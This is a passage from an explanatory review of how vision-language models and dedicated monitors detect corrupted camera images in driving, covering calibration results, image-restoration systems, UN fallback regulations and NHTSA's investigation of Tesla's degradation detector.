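Qwen3.5-9B lost almost a third of its correct answers, but its average confidence seems to have stayed above 90%. Its calibration error rose by about as much as its accuracy fell, as happens when confidence doesn't change. The same is true of Gemma4-E4B. A confidence threshold that accepted these models' answers on clean images would probably have accepted most of them under glare too.

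The AUROC and the ECE in this study evaluate different signals. A VAUQ score can be negative, so it can't serve directly as the confidence in the ECE, and the paper doesn't define the confidence used instead. DriveFusionQA-4B could therefore become slightly better calibrated under glare while its VAUQ score got worse at ranking its answers.

DriveFusionQA-4B is also the clearest case where measuring accuracy alone would miss a problem. Its gain of 1.1 points under glare is about a dozen questions and could easily be chance, but the fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.55 is about two and a half times its standard error. Fog, blur and occlusion showed the same pattern, with smaller falls in AUROC. Someone who checked only accuracy would conclude that these corruptions did the model no harm, even though a gate based on VAUQ would have become worse at detecting the model's mistakes.

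Alpamayo-1.5 shows nearly the reverse. It was the most accurate of the five models on clean images, but its AUROC was barely above chance. Lens occlusion lowered its accuracy from 50.0% to 43.6% and raised its AUROC from 0.52 to 0.61. That rise is too large to put down to chance, and Mammen and colleagues don't explain it. By the same estimate as in the table, Alpamayo was also the only model whose average confidence fell under all four corruptions, by 2 to 5 points, while its accuracy fell by 3 to 6. Of the five models, it came closest to lowering its confidence in line with the damage, although it remained overconfident throughout.

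Each of these AUROCs compares answers within a single condition, so none of them shows whether VAUQ scores were higher on corrupted images than on clean ones. The average score in each condition would show this and help an engineer judge whether a threshold set in clear weather still works in fog, but the paper doesn't report those averages.

### Questions where the signal was weak from the start

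On DrivingVQA, the AUROC on clean images ranged from 0.49 for DriveFusionQA-4B to 0.57 for Alpamayo-1.5, and it did not exceed 0.57 under any corruption. Corruption changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points for any model, and each score had a standard error of about 1.6 points.

As in DriveBench, stable accuracy may only mean that the models made little use of the images. Driving-theory questions often depend on a rule that a model can learn from text. If the image contributes little to the answer, VAUQ's second term has almost nothing to measure, which would also explain the low AUROCs. Mammen and colleagues did not test black images, so the DrivingVQA results are weak evidence of robustness.

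The study also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a scale of 0 to 100, where lower is better, a constant confidence of 50% always scores 25. All five models scored worse than 25 in every condition on both DrivingVQA and NuScenes-QA-mini, so by this measure their confidence was less accurate than assigning 50% to every answer.

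STRIDE-QA Bench was much harder, with accuracies between 7% and 20%. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's AUROC there was 0.34 on clean images and between 0.35 and 0.41 on corrupted ones. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means VAUQ usually rated right answers as less certain than wrong ones, so a gate would have withheld the right answers first. Reversing the score would fix this on STRIDE-QA Bench but cause the same failure on NuScenes-QA-mini, where the model's AUROC was 0.65 on clean images. A car's software would therefore have to identify the kind of question before it could interpret the score.

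The Open Spatial Reasoning results add little evidence because, with only 50 questions, one answer changes accuracy by two points. Qwen3.5-9B got 42% right with clean images and 50% with glare, a difference of four answers. Alpamayo's percentages fit a total of 44 to 47 questions better than a total of 50, which suggests a few of its replies were unusable.

### Darkening everything except the evidence

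Mammen and colleagues also tried to raise accuracy with Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA), a method introduced in *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Liu and colleagues found that the deeper layers of a VLM often attend to the right part of an image even when the answer is wrong. VEA uses that attention to darken the rest of the image, to as little as half its brightness, and then asks the model the question again. In the original tests on documents and photographs containing text, VEA raised the average accuracy of eight models by 4 to 11 points. On the driving questions, the effect depended on the model and the task. Qwen3.5-9B gained 5.5 to 8.6 points on STRIDE-QA Bench across the clean and corrupted conditions, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost 1.2 to 4.0 on NuScenes-QA-mini. Alpamayo-1.5 gained 6.7 to 7.8 points on DrivingVQA but lost 1.3 to 4.1 on STRIDE-QA Bench,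 where the answers often depend on movement, which brightness can't convey. Its gain on DrivingVQA may not be due to VEA alone, because the VEA run allowed replies of up to 512 tokens, compared with 128 in the ordinary run. Its AUROC, ECE and Brier score on DrivingVQA all got worse, although its accuracy rose. VEA usually added less than a second per question, but up to three seconds in the slowest case.

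### Real winter roads

Tests with synthetic glare and fog don't show how models behave in real bad weather. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather* (Awad, Kosireddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 509 dashcam-style clips, with and without snow and with and without a hazardous event. The models recognised winter weather 97% to 99% of the time. Because some clips had no snow, that figure counts false alarms as well as misses, which DriveBench's naming test could not do. The models were much less accurate, at 51% to 79%, about whether there had been an accident. The benchmark scores accuracy and the quality of the written descriptions, but not confidence.

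In *ObsDriveBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models how well each sensor could observe an object. The images come from K-Radar, a set of recordings made in real fog, rain, sleet and snow as well as normal weather. The models received the camera image and overhead images made from lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar data. One group of questions covers visibility, such as whether a given sensor shows an object fully, partly or not at all. Another asks for a suitable fallback when visibility is poor or an object's state is uncertain.

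| | Visibility questions, % correct | Fallback questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5 | 41.9 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.8 | 99.5 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 14.3 | 99.6 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that models know they should be cautious without understanding what is risky. The fallback scores are weaker evidence of corruption awareness than this conclusion suggests. If the cautious option is nearly always correct, a model can score close to 100% by choosing it every time. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 93.6% and 94.7% on the fallback questions whichever combination of sensors it received, so its answers seem to have depended little on the sensor data. The published results don't show how often models chose caution on a clear road, where a needless stop is also a fault.

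Alpamayo's low visibility score is also hard to interpret. On questions about a single sensor, it was right 27% of the time for the camera, 6% for lidar and 4% for radar. Guessing among three levels would give 33%, so many of its replies may have matched none of the options. The overhead lidar and radar images are probably also unlike anything in its training data. Gemini's lead is uncertain because Yan and colleagues used the same model to refine the questions and visibility labels before people checked the questions.

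Real weather had an inconsistent effect on accuracy. GPT-5 answered 40% of the single-sensor visibility questions correctly in normal weather, 38% in fog and 54% in sleet. Most of the difficulty seems to come from the questions themselves.

Training on normal weather alone did not reliably help in bad weather. Yan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on normal weather, which raised its accuracy on those visibility questions from 42% to 65% in normal weather and from 35% to 53% in fog. In snow, however, accuracy fell from 44% to 37%. A second stage of training, on bad weather, brought accuracy to between 63% and 68% in every kind of weather. This stage also switched to reinforcement learning, so the bad-weather data may not account for all of the gain. ObsDriveBench measures only accuracy, so it can't show whether the trained model's confidence also improved.

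### Planned paths and hazard scores

Planning a wrong path matters more than answering a question wrongly. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested planned trajectories on nuScenes recordings with simulated darkness, brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur. For the paper's version of DriveVLM, a planner built on a VLM, darkness increased the average position error by 23% and raised the collision rate from 0.29% to 0.50%. Motion blur raised DriveVLM's collision rate from 0.29% to only 0.38%, but raised that of UniAD, a planner without a language model, from 0.13% to 1.18%. The paper's benchmark, RoboDriveBench, counts errors, collisions and unusable outputs, but doesn't measure whether a planner's confidence falls when its path is bad.

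Liao and colleagues did use probability to choose between paths, though. Their own planner can produce one trajectory from the cameras, one from lidar and one from all its sensors. For 32 sample scenes, they treated the trajectory the model gave the highest probability as the most reliable, and trained the model to agree with it. The collision rate then fell from 0.25% to 0.19% in darkness and from 0.17% to 0.14% in fog, while the average position error improved in darkness but got slightly worse in fog. The drop in collisions suggests that the probabilities carried some useful information. But the paper doesn't report how often the most probable trajectory was the best of the three, and if the model gave a wrong trajectory the highest probability in fog, this method would reinforce the error.

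A monitor could instead ignore the output and measure how far a corruption shifts the model's internal representation of the image. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* tests this on corrupted road scenes with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. For some corruptions, the size of the shift was closely related to the change in the hazard score. Others changed the hazard score substantially while shifting the representation only modestly, so a monitor that measured only the representation would have missed them. Measuring the shift also requires a clean copy of the same scene.

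## Using the model's diagnosis to repair the image

A system can use a VLM's diagnosis, such as "snow", to repair an image as well as to trigger a fallback. Restoration networks remove particular kinds of damage, so a VLM that names the damage can choose which network to run. The DriveBench paper proposes such a system, Robust Agentic Utilization (RAU), and tests whether it helps software locate objects around a car.

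RAU raised detection scores on corrupted images, but nearly all of the gain came from simulated snow. Its tests also don't show that a VLM is needed to choose the network. Much smaller networks can choose repairs or flag a bad camera image, in one case within about two milliseconds.

### Six restorers and a model to choose between them

RAU covers brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur and colour quantisation (a reduction in the number of colours). For each corruption, Xie and colleagues trained a separate copy of AirNet, a restoration network, on pairs of clean and corrupted images. They used 600 images from 100 moments in the nuScenes recordings.

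InternVL2 identifies the corruption, and the matching AirNet restores the image. A separate 3D object detector then uses the restored image to estimate the position, size and motion of nearby objects. An engineer can extend the system to a new corruption by training one more restorer, without retraining the detector. Xie and colleagues add that the system needs extra computation only when the environment changes, because road conditions don't change from frame to frame. That is true of the diagnosis, but the chosen restorer still has to process every frame in bad weather. They don't report how long diagnosis or restoration takes.

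The RAU experiments used two detectors, DETR3D and BEVFormer. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) runs from 0 to 100, with half its weight on finding objects and half on errors in their position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes. Scores on corrupted images are averages over the six corruptions.

| | Clean | Corrupted | Corrupted, with RAU | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
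| DETR3D | 43.41 | 30.76 | 34.12 | 27% |
| BEVFormer | 51.71 | 30.64 | 35.44 | 23% |

Corruption lowered DETR3D's score by 12.65 points, and RAU recovered 3.36 of them. The paper's text reports a 10.9% improvement for BEVFormer and 15.6% for DETR3D, but the scores in its table show that these two figures are swapped.

### Where the gain comes from

The results for each corruption are much less even than the averages suggest.

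| NDS | DETR3D | DETR3D with RAU | BEVFormer | BEVFormer with RAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 17.2 | 39.4 | 16.9 | 41.3 |
| Motion blur | 22.2 | 26.7 | 22.9 | 28.4 |
| Darkness | 28.9 | 29.7 | 25.3 | 29.2 |
| Brightness | 41.8 | 41.1 | 41.7 | 42.8 |
| Fog | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Colour quantisation | 34.0 | 28.8 | 36.4 | 29.7 |

Excluding snow, the average change is a loss of 0.4 points for DETR3D and a gain of 0.9 for BEVFormer. DETR3D recovered most of what it had lost to snow, which is impressive, but the restorers were trained on the same six corruptions used in the test, made with the same software. The scenes were different, so the restorers could not have memorised the answers, though they could still learn to remove the particular flakes the software draws. Real snow also settles on the road and the lens, and removing flakes from the image doesn't reveal the lane markings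 underneath.

With colour quantisation, both detectors did worse on the restored images than on the damaged ones. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the restorer, because quantisation discards information that no network can recover reliably. DETR3D also placed objects less accurately after restoration under four of the six corruptions. In fog, for example, its average position error grew from 0.75 to 0.82 metres.

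InternVL2 named the corruption correctly in 68.4% of cases, averaged over the six types, with accuracy ranging from 17.4% to 100% across types. Xie and colleagues describe it as good enough on weather but weak on corruptions such as motion blur. If a wrong name always led to the wrong restorer, nearly a third of the images received a repair meant for a different corruption.

We don't know how much those mistakes lower the average NDS. To measure this, the study would need one run that gave every image the correct restorer and another that chose restorers at random. If perfect choices raised the average NDS only slightly above RAU's, better diagnosis would help little, and the restorers would be limiting the score. If they raised it a lot, a VLM that diagnosed corruption better would be worth having. Without these runs, we also can't tell how much of the loss on quantised images comes from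 the restorer and how much from the choice of restorer.

The paper also gives each detector's score on clean images without RAU but not with it, so it doesn't show whether InternVL2 would leave a clean image unchanged. RAU might lower scores on clean images, because it slightly lowered DETR3D's scores on the mildest corruptions, brightness and fog, which had reduced them by less than three points. If RAU lowered DETR3D's score on clean images by one point, its average gain of 3.36 points on corrupted images would outweigh that loss only when more than about 23% of all images were corrupted.

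### Whether the choice needs a VLM

RAU's results compare restoration with no restoration, but they don't include a small image classifier in place of InternVL2, or a single general restorer that needs no diagnosis. The general restorer would have been easy to include, because AirNet can itself handle several corruptions with one network. *JarvisIR* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses it that way. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) also uses one restoration network for several kinds of weather before 3D detection, but its scores can't be compared with RAU's because its detector combines camera images with another sensor.

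JarvisIR provides better evidence that a VLM can choose repairs well, although it measures a different outcome. Lin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter VLM to plan a sequence of repairs for road and outdoor scenes, such as removing noise before removing rain, and to pick a tool for each step. The first training stage used 150,000 synthetic examples, with an exhaustive search to find the best sequence for each. The second used real photographs taken at night or in rain, fog or snow, and image-quality models scored the results.

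On 2,000 other real photographs, they ranked each plan among all the possible ones. A fixed plan for each kind of scene, written by a human expert, ranked on average in the top 22.5%. An expert who planned for each image separately reached the top 18.6%, and JarvisIR reached the top 4.8%. The fixed plan is close to what a simple weather classifier with a lookup table would do, so these results are some evidence that choosing a plan for each image helps. They don't show that a VLM has to make the choice, since a small network could be trained on the same 150,000 examples.

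JarvisIR also beat seven general restorers, including AirNet, on all four quality measures. In fog, it scored 74.2 on MUSIQ, one of the four, while the best of the seven scored 64.9. The comparison favours JarvisIR because its training reward used MUSIQ and one of the other measures. But it also led on the two measures that weren't in the reward, so the reward can't explain the whole advantage. All four measures rate how good a picture looks without comparing it with the true scene, and the comparison doesn't include an object detector. RAU's results on quantised images show that a repair can make a detector perform worse.

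Newer systems differ on how much a VLM should do:

- *TIR-Agent* (2026) argues that an untrained VLM is inefficient at ordering and combining repairs, and trains one to call the tools directly.
- *Restore-R1* (2025) has its model write the whole sequence of tool calls at once. Its running time therefore stays nearly constant, while that of AgenticIR, an earlier system that searches for a tool for each fault, grows with the number of faults.
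- *HarnessIR* (2026) uses commercial VLMs for diagnosis and takes between 42 and 64 seconds per image. Changing the VLM made little difference to one of its quality scores, which was 57.5 with Qwen3-VL-32B and 59.6 with Gemini-3.7-Flash.
- *Derain-Agent* (2026) has no VLM in the planning step. A ResNet34, a standard small image network, picks one of several fixed tool sequences for a rainy picture.

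*PrismRestore* (2026) also uses a ResNet34 to choose among eight repairs. It averaged 5 seconds per image, compared with 212 seconds for AgenticIR, which plans with GPT-4. The difference can't be attributed to the planner alone, because PrismRestore also has far fewer restoration networks and makes about half as many tool calls. Still, the result shows that a restoration system can work without a VLM. Even 5 seconds is too long for a moving car, which travels about 70 metres in that time at 50 km/h.

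A VLM may still be easier to extend. Adding a seventh corruption to a classifier means retraining it, whereas a VLM might need only another name in its prompt. RAU doesn't test this, since it uses the same six corruption names and six restorers throughout.

### Small networks that watch the camera

A car that only needs to know whether its camera image is degraded can use a network built for that purpose. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, describes one with 7.9 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the size of InternVL2-8B. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.) It estimates the severity of 12 kinds of degradation, from fog to lens occlusion, and combines them into a health score:

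H = (1 − s₁)^k₁ × (1 − s₂)^k₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^k₁₂

Each severity s lies between 0 and 1, and each exponent k is a weight that Aher set by hand. The weight is 1.30 for fog and 1.84 for lens occlusion. At a severity of 0.3, fog alone gives a score of 0.63 ("degraded"), while lens occlusion alone gives 0.52 ("critical"). Because the terms multiply, one serious fault can bring the score down even if everything else is fine.

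Aher trained the network on simulated damage and compared its warnings with the performance of an object detector, YOLOv8. Under seven of the 12 degradations, the detector eventually lost at least 20% of its accuracy, and the monitor always warned before that point. But it also warned under the other five, where the detector never lost that much. By the formula, a fog severity of only 0.16 brings the score below the warning threshold of 0.8. Early warnings are therefore easy to achieve, and many come while the detector still works well. With image compression, the warning came 0.9 severity units before the detector failed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

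Like a VLM that reports a blurred frame, the monitor detects damage but not whether the damage affects the task. This is clearest for lens occlusion, where the health score correlated with the detector's accuracy at only 0.25, because dirt does little harm unless it covers an object. Aher's network also outputs a map of the unreliable parts of the image. Averaging the map over a detected object's area would give a reliability score for that object, but the reported tests only compare the map with the damaged area, so they don't show whether it predicts detection errors.

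The networks in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) are mainly meant to locate soiling. They label every pixel of a real car-camera image as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. The best network in the main comparison labelled 94.0% of pixels correctly. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 87.4% scored by an older method that labels small tiles, because the older method was tested on a larger version of the dataset.

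Beránek and colleagues also found that the public WoodScape dataset split sequences of nearly identical frames between its training and test sets, so a network could do well by recognising scenes it had already seen. They made a new split that keeps each sequence together. They also found hundreds of images with plainly wrong labels but removed them only from the training data, so the 94.0% partly measures agreement with faulty labels.

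The table lists the two dedicated systems alongside the VLM in RAU. The accuracies come from different tasks and images, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

| | Camera-health monitor | Soiling detector | InternVL2 in RAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Identify real fog, rain or snow | Label the soiling at each pixel of real images | Name one of six simulated corruptions |
| Accuracy | 84.2%, averaged over classes | 94.0% of pixels | 68.4%, averaged over types |
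| False alarms on clean images | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Time per image | 2.27 ms on a desktop graphics card | Not reported | Not reported |

The missing false-alarm rates matter most for use in a car. At 30 frames per second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of clean frames would raise 18 false alarms a minute, unless the software requires several flagged frames in a row before warning. Aher acknowledges that excessive warnings would erode drivers' trust and suggests combining evidence over time, which the present network doesn't do.

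The dedicated monitor is clearly faster. At 2.27 milliseconds, it could check every frame, although a car's computer would probably be slower than the graphics card in the test. A VLM would be more useful for faults outside the monitor's fixed list. Aher's 12 categories leave out dead pixels and a wiper in front of the lens, for example, and the network can't reliably identify a fault it has no category for.

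### Detail that was never in the scene

Restoration can also add errors. *HalluGen* (2025) defines hallucination in restored images as content that looks plausible but is incorrect. In one example from *TaskGuard* (2026), a detector correctly identified a cow in a rainy picture. After a network removed the rain, the picture looked cleaner, but the detector called the cow a horse, with higher confidence than before. In another example, restoration led the detector to report a car where there was none.

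*Robust-U1* (2026) describes a multimodal model that restores its own input before answering, and its results give an idea of how often invented detail affects answers. The model's answers from restored images agreed with its answers from the clean originals 92.3% of the time, and 4.1% of the answers changed for the worse. Some of those changes may come from damage that the restoration failed to remove rather than from detail it invented.

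The risk should be greatest where the image holds the least information. In the thickest fog that Fauzan and Surya simulated, objects at typical distances leave no trace in the image. A restorer that draws a clear road there has no visual evidence for it, much like a VLM that answers from its language prior. To limit the harm, TaskGuard estimates whether each restoration will help the detector and keeps the original image if not, as it did with the cow.

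Restoration may also remove the evidence a gate needs. If a network turns a foggy frame into a sharp picture of an empty road, a VLM given only the restored frame may be less likely to choose "too unclear" or lower its confidence. The gate would therefore need a quality signal from the original frame. Xie and colleagues suggest restoring images before a VLM answers questions about them but leave this to future work, so RAU's results don't show how restoration would affect the VLM's confidence.

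## Fallback in driving systems on the road

When a gate in a car detects that the camera images are unreliable, it has to hand the driving to a person or another system. It must signal early enough for the handover to work, and it must avoid false alarms while the images are fine, which is most of the time. AUROC and calibration error don't measure how early a signal arrives, and a detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms if bad images are rare.

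Some cars already have detectors for poor visibility, including those running Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. The US road-safety agency has been investigating since October 2024 whether FSD fails in glare, fog and dust. The agency's documents don't identify the detector as a VLM, so the case isn't evidence about VLMs, but it shows how a corruption signal can fail on real roads and what outsiders need to know to judge one.

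### Who takes over

Much of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. Fog can take a car outside that domain, and the system may then need a person to take over. J3016 calls the signal for this a request to intervene, UN regulations call it a transition demand, and researchers often call it a takeover request. When the trip can't or shouldn't continue, the driver or the system brings the car to a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition.

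With driver assistance, the driver is responsible throughout. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum for vehicle regulations, accepts in its rules for "driver control assistance systems" that such a system may not recognise certain environmental conditions. It expects the driver to be in control at all times, so the driver has to notice whatever the system misses.

Automated lane keeping requires less of the driver. UNECE Regulation 157 requires the system to hand over safely and to be able to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. UNECE explains in the introduction that the system must also switch off any built-in screen the driver is using for something else as soon as it issues a transition demand. The driver may therefore have been watching a film until the handover began, so a corruption signal has to come early enough for the driver to look up and work out what is happening.

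A driverless car has no human driver to take over. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that UNECE's forum adopted the first global rules for such vehicles on 24 June 2026, with common safety requirements and a shared validation method. Manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and must monitor and report on vehicles in service (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). If a car depends on detecting bad camera images, a convincing demonstration would presumably have to include the detector's miss rate.

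Negotiators were still changing the fallback requirements in the last months before adoption, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. One draft amendment in its *ADS* (2026) replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with a fallback to a "mitigated risk" condition. The newer phrase is a weaker guarantee, which seems right, since another vehicle can still hit a stopped car.

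A proposal for a parallel technical regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists, calls for a description of how an automated feature responds to failures, such as through redundancy or "diversity of systems". The difference matters for corrupted images. Suppose a car runs a VLM-based planner beside a conventional one, with an evaluator that chooses between their paths. If both planners use the same cameras, fog hides the same pedestrian from both, and they may agree on a path straight through. An evaluator that checks only whether the planners agree would then approve that path. The planners' confidence might not help, since Alpamayo was overconfident in Mammen and colleagues' tests. The evaluator needs evidence from a source other than the fogged cameras, or a check on the images themselves.

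### Tesla's degradation detector

FSD relies only on cameras to see the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced what the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) calls a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA suspects that the software often fails to do either.

| Date | Event |
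|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A fatal crash happens in reduced visibility with FSD in use |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits its report of that crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to the detector |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, citing four crashes |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, citing nine crashes |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 numbered requests for information |
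| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA gives Tesla more time for eight of them |

The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The preliminary evaluation covered 2,410,002, according to NHTSA's closing document of the same title. The later count includes newer model years, so the increase alone doesn't mean the suspected fault has spread. The nine crashes killed one person and injured another.

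In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's replies to the agency revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which the detector gave no alert or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of those additional crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

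A degradation detector is meant to prevent camera problems from going unnoticed. Glare or dust can hide a vehicle from the cameras, but a driver who is warned in time can still brake for it. If the detector also misses the glare or dust, the car keeps going as though the road were clear, and the driver gets no warning.

Tesla analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the updated detector "may have affected" three of them. Affecting a crash could mean preventing it or only producing an earlier alert, and NHTSA reports no similar claim for the other six. Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has since asked Tesla to describe the capability in technical terms, provide the test results, and identify the vehicles that have it.

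The evidence against the original detector is stronger than the evidence against the update. NHTSA says both versions raise concerns, but in March 2026 it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so it couldn't compare the two versions. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents, which may help it do so.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars also can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how often FSD was running when a car met fog or glare. Crash reports leave out the drives on which a warning worked and the misses that ended safely. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying these crashes consistently, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting.

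### Whether the driver should have noticed

NHTSA says in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the drivers supervising FSD may have been unaware that conditions had inhibited it, or that it was up to them to avoid the hazard. A driver sees the road but not the camera image. With a sun visor down, the driver may have a tolerable view ahead while a camera facing the same sun records mostly white. This counters an obvious defence of FSD, that a supervising driver can see fog through the windscreen and shouldn't need software to point it out. The UN rules for driver assistance take roughly that view of responsibility.

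NHTSA also lists 15 examples of public statements about FSD and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed these statements would have less reason to take over in fog, and would need the warning more.

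Even a timely warning helps only if the driver can respond to it. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla struck a parked police car on a closed stretch of freeway in California, and its driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or established that poor visibility played a part. If the driver's account is right, a yellow message on a screen would not have helped him.

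The same article treats NHTSA's visibility investigation as still open. The upgrade to an engineering analysis could provide the basis for a recall, according to a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics. A remedy could be new software, as it was for Tesla's Smart Summon, which brings a parked car to its owner. NHTSA closed its investigation of Smart Summon after a series of updates, some of which reduced how often the system failed to detect that snow or condensation was blocking a camera, according to *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026).

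### The measurements NHTSA asked for

The July letter is a good guide to what anyone needs to know before relying on a corruption detector. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as a condition the car can't clear itself, so general rain and darkness may fall outside the definition because the car has wipers and headlights. This boundary is more practical than a severity level because it separates problems the car can fix from those that call for fallback.

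The agency asks Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It wants the severity of each condition given in physical measures where they exist, such as visibility range or fog density. It also asks which conditions the system can't recognise at all. Fauzan and Surya similarly argued for measuring fog in metres.

NHTSA requests the sizes of the training, validation and test sets for two versions of the detector, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and the number of examples in each set with fog, glare or airborne dust. It also requests the classification thresholds and the counts of true and false positives and negatives. These requests suggest that both versions are classifiers trained on labelled examples, much like the dedicated soiling detectors, though these documents don't disclose Tesla's description of how they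 work.

NHTSA also asks whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds when it developed or introduced photon counting. If the new processing lets the driving software see through glare, a detector with its old threshold may keep raising alarms about images that are now usable. The processing could also change the detector's own input, in which case a threshold chosen on the old images might miss real failures.

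In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla studied how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. It also asks what confidence value triggers each alert and whether a driver can swipe the alert away. Finally, it asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including any correct detections lost as a result.

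NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline to 23 September 2026 for eight answers, including those on the alerts and on unnecessary braking. Tesla's answers on the detectors' error counts were due on 12 August.

### Seven false alarms an hour

Error counts matter so much because degraded images are rare on most drives. In a hypothetical example, a detector checks 10,000 ten-second windows, or about 28 hours of driving, and 1% of them have degraded images. It catches 95% of those and raises a false alarm on 2% of the rest.

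| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded windows | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other windows | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Both error rates look low, but the detector raises 198 false alarms, about seven an hour, and only 32% of its alarms are right. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

share right = s × d / (s × d + f × (1 − d))

Here d is the share of windows that are degraded, s is the share of degraded windows the detector catches, and f is its false-alarm rate on the other windows.

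The same detector's alarms would be right much more often in a hard winter. If 20% of the windows were degraded, it would raise 1,900 correct alarms and 160 false ones, so 92% of its alarms would be right. It would also miss 100 degraded windows instead of five. A manufacturer that tested it only in bad weather would overestimate how often its alarms are right in summer.

With 1% of windows degraded, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.28% to bring false alarms down to one an hour. Raising the threshold would do that, but more degraded windows would go undetected. NHTSA asked about this trade-off in connection with unnecessary braking.

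A real VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, declined to name objects in 95% of Fauzan and Surya's pictures where fog cut visibility to 7.8 m, and in 3% of the clear ones. At those rates, the same 10,000 windows would produce 297 false alarms, nearly 11 an hour, and 24% of all alarms would be correct. These figures overstate the model's usefulness, because a car needs a warning in much thinner fog, where the model declined less often.

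The calculation also counts an alarm as correct whenever the image is degraded, even when the car could have driven on safely. If the damage affects the driving in only a third of the 95 windows, fallback would be needed for about 32 of the 293 alarms, or 11%.

### Averaging over frames

A camera produces many frames a second, so an engineer can require the detector to flag several of them before the system raises an alarm. Suppose the detector judges each frame separately, with the same 95% and 2% rates, and its errors are independent across frames.

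| Rule | Degraded scenes caught | False alarms on clear scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 95% | 2% |
| Three flagged out of three | 86% | 0.0008% |
| At least two flagged out of three | 99.3% | 0.12% |

Requiring the detector to flag all three frames nearly eliminates false alarms but makes it miss more degraded scenes. Requiring two out of three reduces both false alarms and misses. If a two-out-of-three vote decided each window in the earlier example, false alarms would fall from 198 to about 12, and the detector would miss fewer than one degraded window on average.

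Real errors are rarely independent, though. At 30 frames a second, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so whatever misled the detector in one is probably still there in the next. A wet road that reflects a pale sky may look like glare for as long as the car is on it. If the detector makes the same mistake in all three frames, the vote leaves the rates at 95% and 2%.

A mixture of the two kinds of error is more likely. Suppose half of the false alarms come from scenes that the detector misjudges every time, and the other half are random. Voting removes nearly all the random ones and none of the others, which leaves a false-alarm rate of about 1%, or three to four an hour. Voting over more frames would not help, because the remaining errors are persistent.

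Persistent misses are more dangerous. The five missed windows in the illustration could be scattered through 28 hours of driving, or they could all fall within a single 50-second dust cloud of a kind absent from the detector's training data. At 100 km/h, a car covers 1.4 km in that time. The miss rate is 5% in both cases. NHTSA's question about how many fog, glare and dust examples the training sets contained concerns the second case.

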